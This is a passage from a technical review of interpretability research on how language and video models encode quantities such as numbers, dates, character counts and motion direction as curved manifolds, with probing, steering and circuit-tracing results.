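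Cacioli's results are much weaker evidence against digit-wise codes. The logarithm explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance that was not shared with digit count, and digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. But digit count measures only the length of a number, not the value of each digit, which is what the digit-wise account concerns. Only two of the 26 numbers, 15 and 150, have more than one non-zero digit, so the test contains few of the pairs that would reveal digit circles. Cacioli also planned to search for periodic structure, but only if the other models fitted badly, and they never did.

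*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) is the main source for the digit-wise account. It uses circular probes, which place the ten values of a digit at equal angles around a circle. These probes recover individual digits accurately, though less well in larger numbers. If digit circles were the entire code, a linear probe for the value of numbers from 0 to 999 would reach an R² of only 0.63, because it could recover each digit only roughly from its circle.

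An intervention by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that language models represent digits separately. They asked Mistral-7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234, and replaced the activation at the 7 with the one from a run in which the first number was 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9. Yet a linear probe at that position can recover 567, the whole number up to that digit. Mistral gives each digit its own token, which may be why it handles them separately.

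Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds wave-like patterns in the vectors for such tokens in most of the models it examines from three families. A few frequencies account for most of the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends this to numbers in natural text, where probes built from sine and cosine waves worked well in six models. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that at layer 25, but not at layer 15, activations just before the answer to a three-digit addition form a ring ordered by the answer's hundreds digit.

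Sine and cosine coordinates with fixed periods are called Fourier features. A wave with period 10 varies with the last digit and a wave with period 1,000 varies with the rough size, so one probe can recover digit circles and another a smooth scale from the same set of waves. Waves alone cannot explain the compressed spacing of larger numbers, because distances between Fourier features depend only on the difference between two numbers, which would put 100 and 200 as far apart as 800 and 900. The evidence therefore suggests that the activation contains both a compressed scale and waves. A proper test would fit both parts to the same activations, using numbers with many different digits.

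### Comparing candidate shapes

A more general approach is to propose several shapes and measure which one fits best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) expresses each shape as a rule for the distance between two labels. If t is the time between two dates as a fraction of a year, a line predicts a distance of t. A circle of radius 1 predicts 2·sin(πt), which grows until the dates are half a year apart and then shrinks. For clusters, the distance is 0 within a category and 1 between categories.

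For each rule, the method finds the linear projection of the activations, here into three dimensions, whose distances best match the rule. It then measures the mismatch, called stress, on examples left out of the fit:

stress = Σ(projected distance − ideal distance)² ÷ Σ(ideal distance)².

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about three people, such as their birthdays, followed by a question whose answer is one of the names. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, the following shapes fitted best in the five instruction-tuned models:

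| Quantity | Question | Best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Who was first? | Circle |
| Date in the year | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters |
| Year of a historical event | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle |
| Duration, from 1 day to 4 years | Whose workshop ends first? | Logarithmic line |
| Frequency, from daily to every 6 years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line |
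| Time of day | Who was last? | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) |

The first two rows involve the same quantity but have different shapes, so the shape depends on the question as well as the quantity. A claim about how a model represents dates therefore has to specify the token and the task.

A linear probe would barely reveal that years lie on a semicircle. If the years are evenly spaced along it, the probe's R² is 0.986, the same as for a joint that covers half a turn. The method also favours a sphere over a flat map in all three models that Tiblias and colleagues tested on cities. Gurnee and Tegmark had looked only at flat projections.

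The comparison covers only the shapes on the list. It searches for a good three-dimensional view, so a shape that appears as a circle in that view may bend further in other dimensions. Scores for rival shapes were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. They also caution that the durations and frequencies in their prompts were spaced logarithmically, which might have produced the logarithmic lines.

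### Learning which functions are readable

A normal linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe, introduced by Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, learns the target as well. Let x be the activation and z the year. The probe searches for a function f and weights w that make

f(z) ≈ w·x + b

as accurate as possible. It requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect and useless answer, and it penalises functions that bend sharply. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

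The list of functions reveals the shape. If years lie along a straight line, the only readable functions are straight ramps, and the search finds nothing after the first. If they lie on a flat circle, it finds a sine and a cosine. A second regression then finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function, and the estimated curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

Modell applied this method to Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's names of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. For time, the first function was nearly linear, so the original year probe had found the most readable function, but several others were readable too. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, the first five roughly separated the decades, with R² scores of 0.34 to 0.44 on new names. For space, the most readable function scored higher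 than either latitude or longitude, and many of the 32 rotated functions were concentrated on individual states.

The activations for years therefore lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, and those for places lie on a bent sheet. The state-sized functions also give some support to the idea that the map is partly organized by region. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured a similar scheme, in which the model represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales.

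Modell then used the curve, fitted in three dimensions, to steer the model toward each target year z between 1950 and 2020 by adding 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of a work's title. The test covered 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade. Success was the probability that the model completed a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target.

Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade of release. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onwards steering did no better than no steering. The steered model still produced a year about as often as the unsteered model, except for targets in the 1950s. A probe can still read the release date at layer 20, but the date at that token position no longer affects the answer, perhaps because later tokens have already copied it. Modell compared the results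 with unsteered runs rather than with steering along a straight line, so they show that the curve affects the output, but not that following it works better than following a straight line.

### Features that are functions over a space

Some features are functions rather than single values. For example, a network might store how likely a mug is to be in each direction around a robot, which is a function that assigns a probability to every direction s. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call this a feature field and decode it with a linear field probe. The probe has a vector p(s) for every direction, and it estimates the function at s as the dot product p(s)·x, where x is the network's activation vector. As s varies, the vectors p(s) trace out a curve in activation space.

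Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this curve determines which functions the network can represent linearly. If p(s) is the plain circle (cos s, sin s), each of these functions is a single cosine wave, with one hump and one trough. The network could represent a belief that the mug is on the left, but not a belief that it is equally likely to be on the left or the right, which has two humps. Adding cos 2s and sin 2s as coordinates makes the second belief possible and turns the flat circle into a rippled curve. Representing uncertainty about an angle therefore takes more dimensions than storing only the angle, which is another reason the curve bends.

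*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies the method to a Llama 3.2 model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution. The probes distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Probes for neighbouring means are similar, and they interpolate smoothly between the trained values. The paper concludes that the mean is "linearly represented as a field", although the activations lie on a curved manifold that the probes cover in pieces. This is a much looser sense of "linear" than representation along a single direction. A replication, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, recovered these qualitative properties but could not reproduce the size of the interpolation effect.

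### What a high R² leaves open

A high R² from a linear probe does not establish the shape of the code, and it leaves other questions open too. For example, a linear probe for the character count reaches an R² of 0.985, even though the count is represented along a rippled curve.

A probe with a high score can also fail outside the range of its training data. Suppose a network stores only the logarithm of a number, and an engineer fits a linear probe for the number itself on values from 100 to 200. The R² is 0.99, but the probe predicts 429 for 1,000. Holding out part of the data is a better test if that part lies at the edge of the range. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out one century of historical figures at a time, the error for the largest model rose only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119. But most centuries have neighbours on both sides, so this mainly tests interpolation.

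A readable quantity also does not have to influence the output. Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes can read a number at every token after it, but replacing the activations at those tokens had almost no effect on the sum, except at the last token. When they added the probe's direction at the last token, in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer 73 percent of the time. This shows some causal influence, but any larger answer counted as a success, so the result is not evidence that the direction controls the size of the change.

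Cacioli found that moving activations along the magnitude direction at layer 5 of Llama 3 changed the probability of a comparison answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as moving them along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, and the experiment tried only one, so the late layers may still use magnitude in some other way.

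The evidence that the model uses what the probe finds is better for dates. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to Llama 3.2 3B in only the two dimensions that contain the circle of dates, and the model's answers became less accurate. The same noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on something in those two dimensions, although adding noise cannot establish whether it uses the circular arrangement in its computation.

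## Tracing how language models compute with circles and curves

A probe can show that a language model's activations contain a quantity, and adding noise can show that the model's output depends on it. To find out what the model does with the quantity, researchers have to follow it from layer to layer and change it along the way. They have done this for calendar questions, addition, and line breaks in fixed-width text.

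### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features, which no rotation can split into independent parts, without deciding in advance which quantities to look for. They started from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary feature has one fixed direction, so a sparse autoencoder needs several of them to reproduce a circle. Engels and colleagues expected these features to point in similar directions, so they grouped features by direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and tested the shape of the resulting points.

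The test gives two scores to a set of points in a plane. To compute the first, a program rotates the axes step by step and estimates the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The score is the lowest value at any rotation, so it is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The second score is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some straight line. The band extends on either side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. If the points mix two features that never occur together, they might lie on two crossing lines, in which case the share is at least half. For points spread evenly around a circle, the share is about 22 percent. An irreducible feature has a high first score and a low second score.

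Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of features from GPT-2 on the two scores combined. The groups for weekdays (9th), years of the twentieth century (15th) and months (28th) each formed a circle with its values in order. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 10 and 8 correctly, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

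To test whether the two better models use their circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps the activation at the weekday's token to a point on a circle. They replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the new point is Friday's, a model that uses the circle to identify the day should answer Sunday. In early layers, this intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

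To check whether the weekdays lie on a continuous circle or are only seven separate clusters arranged in a ring, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the activation for the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the activation for the late phrase lay closer to Tuesday. The plane containing the ring thus has positions for times between the days, though the researchers only plotted these positions and did not test whether the model uses them.

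### Adding numbers by turning angles

On a circle, moving forward by some number of days is a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models add ordinary numbers in a similar way. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 77 to 98 percent accuracy. They modelled the activation for a number a as

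h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is a straight line and the others are Fourier features. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. For comparison they inserted the complete activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the complete activation:

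| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |

For addition, most of the helix's effect comes from the circles. The helix does better than the polynomial, a smooth curve with the same number of terms, so its success is not just due to its flexibility. For multiplication and division, the helix does worse than principal components, which suggests that these tasks also use something in the activations that the helix doesn't capture.

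The sum 8 + 6 shows how the circles can add. On a circle with period T, each unit turns the angle by 360/T degrees:

| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 6 | Sum of the angles | Numbers with that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 100 | 28.8° | 21.6° | 50.4° | 14, 114, … |

The circle with period 100 is enough to distinguish 14 from the other numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 14 into 15. Those two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

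The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to compute the new coordinates from the old ones. If α is the angle for 8 and β the angle for 6, then

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β,

and similarly for the sine. With period 10, 8 is at (0.309, −0.951) and 6 is at (−0.809, −0.588). The new cosine is 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.809, and the new sine is 0.588. This is the point at 144 degrees, where numbers ending in 4 lie. Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and no weighted sum of the two activations can do that. The quantities lie in flat planes that linear probes can read, but adding them requires a non-linear step.

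Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J's attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and its MLP layers, which process each token separately. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. The evidence for the rotation's inputs and output is stronger than the evidence for the rotation itself, which the researchers could not isolate. They suspect that the MLP layers use identities like the one above, but small networks trained on similar problems sometimes use a different method.

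### Six months after August

A model that represents the months on a circle could find the month six months after August with one rotation. If January is at 30 degrees and each later month adds 30, August is at 240 degrees. Six more months add 180 degrees, which gives 420. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 60 degrees, the position of February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses an extra step to work out which month is six months after August. It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same circles as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the token for "August". At the last token, where the model combines the month with the number, the sum is already present after layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25.

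They checked this by copying part of the activation from one kind of prompt into another. When they copied the part that holds the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 percent of cases, and never a month. The occasional 114 makes sense if the model relies on the circles, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. Month questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them into addition problems produced different numbers.

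The longer route also explains some mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, copying still recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that the same model answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, which requires no conversion across the end of the year. With sums up to 96, its overall accuracy is 36 percent.

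Feucht and colleagues also found neurons that may carry out the rotation. In the MLP at layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, write mainly into the part of the activation that holds the sum. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups that correspond to circles with different periods. Without the two neurons for odd and even, the model put more probability on numbers next to the right answer, as one would expect if the small circles separate neighbours.

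Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds to the starting month, weekday or hour and the other to the number added. A rotation requires products of this kind. But for ordinary addition, both sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, so their roles are less clearly separated.

Two experiments suggest that the circles are only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues steered the calendar answers by setting the angles on these circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Todd and colleagues trained a copy of the model to do better on months, which also made its circles cleaner. Transplanting only the cleaner circles into the original model raised accuracy from 36.3 to 37.3 percent.

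The periods probably come from the way people write numbers. In one experiment from *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a network trained to add numbers in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the representation of the weekday or month in early layers, at the token for that word. If later layers use the circle to identify August and then look up its number, moving the point on the circle changes the answer even though the model does no rotation there. But the circular representation did wrongly suggest that the model computes the answer by rotation. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not trace how the model turns 14 into February.

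### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete account of how a language model uses a curve concerns line breaking, a task with no numbers in the text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens, without character counts or an image of the page.

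Gurnee and colleagues studied line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Eight characters remain, but "aluminum" needs nine with its space, so the line should break. If the atomic number had been 50, the next word would have been "tin", which fits.

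The linear probe for the character count has an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. To find the shape of the representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations separately for each count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 percent of their variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix.

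Gurnee and colleagues also described this curve with features. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 10 million features, and found ten that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. The features for longer counts cover wider ranges. At most counts two features are active, and adding up the active ones reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

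To check that the model uses the six dimensions, the researchers removed the main directions of the curve from a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. In a second experiment, they changed the count in the aluminum example from 42 to some other value c. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, the new activation is

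a − μ(42) + μ(c).

They did this in three neighbouring layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the part within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. The experiment shows that the model uses positions on the curve. It does not test whether a single steering vector for "more characters" would work, because the added vector depends on both the old count and the new one.

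### From a curve to a straight boundary

Attention heads do most of the counting. Several heads in the first layer count from the previous line break, each over a different range. One of them attends to the break for about the first four tokens of a line and writes a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. It then attends to recent tokens instead and writes a count of about 40, with a correction for tokens shorter or longer than average.

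The output of each of these heads lies nearly along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Suppose one head moves the activation to the right as the count goes from 0 to 50, and another moves it upward as the count goes from 50 to 100. Together they trace a path with a corner at 50, and more heads with overlapping ranges would round off the corner. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

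The model also has a curve for the line width, which it stores at the line breaks. It computes how close the margin is by comparing the two curves. In the activations, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Some attention heads multiply both vectors by matrices that rotate one curve relative to the other. The vector for a count then aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width, so these heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the margin is near.

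As a simplified example, suppose both curves are circles on which each character spans 2.4 degrees. A width of 50 is then at 120 degrees and a count of 42 is at 100.8. A head that rotates every count forward by 19.2 degrees aligns these two vectors, giving a similarity of 1. The same rotation aligns the vectors whenever eight characters remain, whatever the width. But at a width of 50 and a count of 22, when 28 characters remain, the similarity after rotation is still 0.67. Averaging in two more circles that turn two and three times as fast lowers it to −0.08. The extra bends that let the curve represent more values also make the comparison more precise.

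A single attention head can respond in nearly the same way to different numbers of remaining characters, as one that Gurnee and colleagues examined does for 5 and 17. The model uses several heads with different rotations, and their outputs add up to a new curve that lies mostly in two dimensions and has a separate point for each number of remaining characters.

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, along curves that now bend only moderately. If we plot characters remaining horizontally and word length vertically, the aluminum example is at (8, 9) and the tin example is at (8, 4). A diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so one weighted sum is enough to decide whether the next word fits.

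Gurnee and colleagues applied the separating plane they found from averaged activations to real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place with a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors are due to the model's uncertainty about the next word rather than to the plane.

This circuit satisfies some versions of the linear representation hypothesis and violates others. A linear probe can recover the count, even though the model does not represent it along a single direction. To compare two curves, the model applies a rotation, which is a linear map, but then multiplies one vector by the other. In the last stage, the two quantities combine by addition and a linear boundary separates the cases. Someone who examined only that stage would find a nearly straight code, partly because it covers only about 15 characters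 instead of 150.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict a way to disrupt it. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion. They tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mainly symbols from code, and pairs that drew away more attention tended to disrupt it more.

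Other models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports linear probes with an R² from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. The best layer was never among the first two, and in most models three dimensions held at least 94 percent of the variance of the averages. This replication did not change any activations, but Todd and colleagues did so in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main dimensions at layer 5 made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones had little effect. As with the months, however, transplanting a cleaner curve from a better-trained copy barely helped, reducing the average error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

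### A family of features or one curve

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the ten features are directions, so the model still represents the count linearly, just with ten features instead of one. Gurnee and colleagues largely accept that describing the count by which features are active, and how strongly, is equivalent to describing it as a position on a curve, with the features marking points along it. The two descriptions contain the same information, apart from small reconstruction errors. One can also describe the attention heads either as rotating a curve or as a table of connections between count features and width features.

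The feature description requires keeping track of more than the geometric one because it breaks a simple rotation into many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". But a program can find features without researchers first specifying what to look for. Gurnee's team first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they had not realised that the model stores the count and the width separately.

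Despite the equivalence, the count itself does not lie along one direction. As a line gets longer, one feature fades out while the next fades in. Strengthening the feature for 45 to 65 characters does not keep increasing the count, and turning on the first and last features together does not correspond to any count. The features' values therefore depend on one another, and the curve describes which combinations occur.

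It is also unclear how well the equivalence holds for other quantities. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses an artificial circle to show that a sparse autoencoder can slightly reduce its training error by covering the circle with more and more features, perhaps in place of rarer ones. The number of features would then depend on the size of the dictionary rather than on the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found count features with very similar ranges, which suggests that this did not happen there. However, some features split into versions that respond most strongly to different line widths.

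Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean ways for features to represent a curve. A small group of features can span the flat space that contains the curve, with all of them active at every point, or each feature can cover its own stretch of the curve. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features and more of them than the curve has dimensions. Some features for years covered a decade, while others were active for years with the same last digit.

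A single such feature shows only part of the quantity. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of individual features often missed their role in tracking position. Grouping the features is also difficult. Engels and colleagues identified the weekday and month circles by grouping features that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed to group the features for colours, days and temperatures correctly. Features for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Statistics about which features are often or rarely active together separated the groups better, though Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a workaround until there are methods for finding curves directly.

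## Speed, direction and acceleration in video models

A language model reads "50 km/h" as text, but a model trained on video has to work out speed and direction from changing pixels, which is closer to what a robot has to do. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for these quantities in two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They concluded that the direction of motion is spread over dozens of dimensions and is hard to change by steering along any one of them. They have good evidence for where direction appears in the network, but much weaker evidence for how many dimensions it takes.

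### Videos of a rolling ball

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 are encoders, networks that turn a clip into activations. Both learned from clips with large parts hidden, V-JEPA 2 by predicting the activations for the hidden parts and VideoMAE-v2 by filling in the missing pixels. They divide a clip into patches, small squares of the picture lasting two frames, and keep a separate vector for each patch.

Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 overhead videos of a single ball moving in a straight line without friction. The videos combine eight directions, 45 degrees apart, with seven speeds and seven starting positions. Another 280 videos show the ball speeding up from rest at one of five constant accelerations. Each video lasts two-thirds of a second. The researchers averaged the activations over all the patches in a video and fitted linear probes at every layer. The direction probes predicted the sine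 and cosine of the angle.

Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could not read direction reliably until about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to between 85 and 95 percent. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Direction also became easier to read at this depth in videos of several colliding objects, although the probes explained far less of the variance.

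They take the early readability of acceleration as evidence that the model doesn't first compute velocity. The videos can't establish this, because every accelerating ball starts from rest. A ball with twice the acceleration therefore covers twice the distance in the same time, at twice the average speed, and a probe that read only average speed would score just as well.

Direction appears late partly because the location of the information changes. In early layers, a probe on the averaged activations can already predict direction with some success, but no single patch contains enough information to determine it. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction becomes readable from single patches between layers 7 and 8. From about that depth, a probe fitted to one half of the picture also works on the other half.

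To find out how the model computes direction, Joseph and colleagues stopped attention heads in these layers from attending to nearby patches. They then fitted probes for direction, for possible and impossible scenes, and for the objects in photographs:

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
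| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and in time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The model evidently computes direction by comparing patches that are close together in space and time. The last two rows also suggest that judging plausibility doesn't depend on direction in any simple way, since accuracy is higher where direction is almost unreadable. This intervention shows how the representation forms but doesn't test whether anything later in the model uses it.

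By contrast, *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) found that linear probes of Wan 2.2, a video generation model, could read an object's position from the first block of layers onwards, but its velocity only weakly at any depth. This is compatible with the result from Joseph and colleagues, because they probed whole clips, while Jain and Wu probed each object at each moment. A clip contains an object's earlier and later positions, so a probe may be able to compute its motion from them even if the network has no separate representation of velocity at any one moment.

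### A ring of tuned units

Joseph and colleagues also examined single units, the individual numbers inside a layer. For each unit they fitted

response = b₀ + b₁·cos θ + b₂·sin θ,

where θ is the ball's direction. The peak of this wave gives the unit's preferred direction. By layer 8, many units follow such a wave closely, and their preferred directions cover the full 360 degrees. In the first layer, the tuning is weak and disorganized. The pattern resembles the population codes for direction in visual and motor cortex. The researchers found no similar ring for speed.

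If every unit followed such a wave exactly, the activations would lie on a flat circle, and two dimensions would be enough to steer direction. But when Joseph and colleagues moved activations within the plane of the ring, the direction that a probe decoded hardly changed. They inferred that the representation has more than two dimensions and tried to count them.

### Counting directions by removing them

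The paper counts the dimensions that encode a variable by fitting a probe, projecting its weight vectors out of the activations, fitting a new probe to what is left, and repeating until the probes fail. Each direction probe counts as two dimensions because it has one weight vector for the sine and one for the cosine. By this count, direction takes up about 40 to 50 dimensions in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, while the distinction between possible and impossible scenes takes up about 20. The counts are not very stable, since the paper also gives figures for direction at layer 8 that correspond to 50 and 136 dimensions.

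These numbers are too large to describe the shape of the representation. The videos contain only eight directions, so there are eight average activations, and eight points always fit into a flat space of seven dimensions. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Removing the differences between the eight averages, which takes at most seven dimensions, would therefore leave linear classifiers able only to guess. Possible and impossible scenes have only two averages, so removing one dimension would be enough.

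The count is higher because the method removes the directions that probes use to predict a variable, rather than the directions along which the network stores it. In the earlier example of a robot hand, the network stores height along (1, 0) and speed along (1, 1), so the activation is (height + speed, speed) and the probe for height has weights (1, −1). Removing the probe's direction leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, height + 2 × speed. If height and speed vary independently and by the same amount, a second probe can still predict height from this sum with an R² of 0.2, so the method counts two dimensions for height. Removing (1, 0) instead would have erased height in one step.

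Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that a reversible change of coordinates can raise the count in this construction from one to two, although the activations contain the same information and one well-chosen edit still erases the concept. They also tested the procedure with Joseph and colleagues' training settings and stopping rule, on artificial activations with four coordinates, two holding the sine and cosine of a direction and two holding irrelevant numbers. With 4,000 examples, the procedure correctly stopped after one probe in all 20 runs. When they added the irrelevant numbers to the sine and cosine, it used 5.75 probes on average, even with a limit of eight. At two dimensions per probe, that would be 11.5 dimensions, although the space has only four.

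Small samples inflate the count further. With 500 examples, the procedure continued past the first probe in 9 of 20 runs even when the coordinates were unmixed. Joseph and colleagues had 392 videos and 1,024 coordinates.

The same problem affects real activations. Jin and colleagues fitted probes to V-JEPA 2 for whether a hand is touching an object. The first probe's AUC was 0.822 both before and after a reversible change of coordinates. After ten removals, the AUC was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 in the transformed ones. They object only to treating the count as the number of dimensions of a concept, and accept that the tuned units and the steering results remain evidence about the model in its own coordinates.

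Joseph and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the direction and plausibility probes use. These overlap by 7 to 13 percent, about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes, and the researchers concluded that the model does not reuse direction to judge plausibility. The angles between probes also depend on the coordinates, so the attention experiment is better evidence for that conclusion.

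### Steering with a probe as the judge

In the steering experiment, Joseph and colleagues tried to turn every ball's direction to 90 degrees by editing the activations at layer 8. They took one or more probes from the removal procedure and solved for the change, within the span of the probes' weight vectors, that makes every probe output 90 degrees. Steering with one probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while steering with all of them reduced it to below 0.5 degrees.

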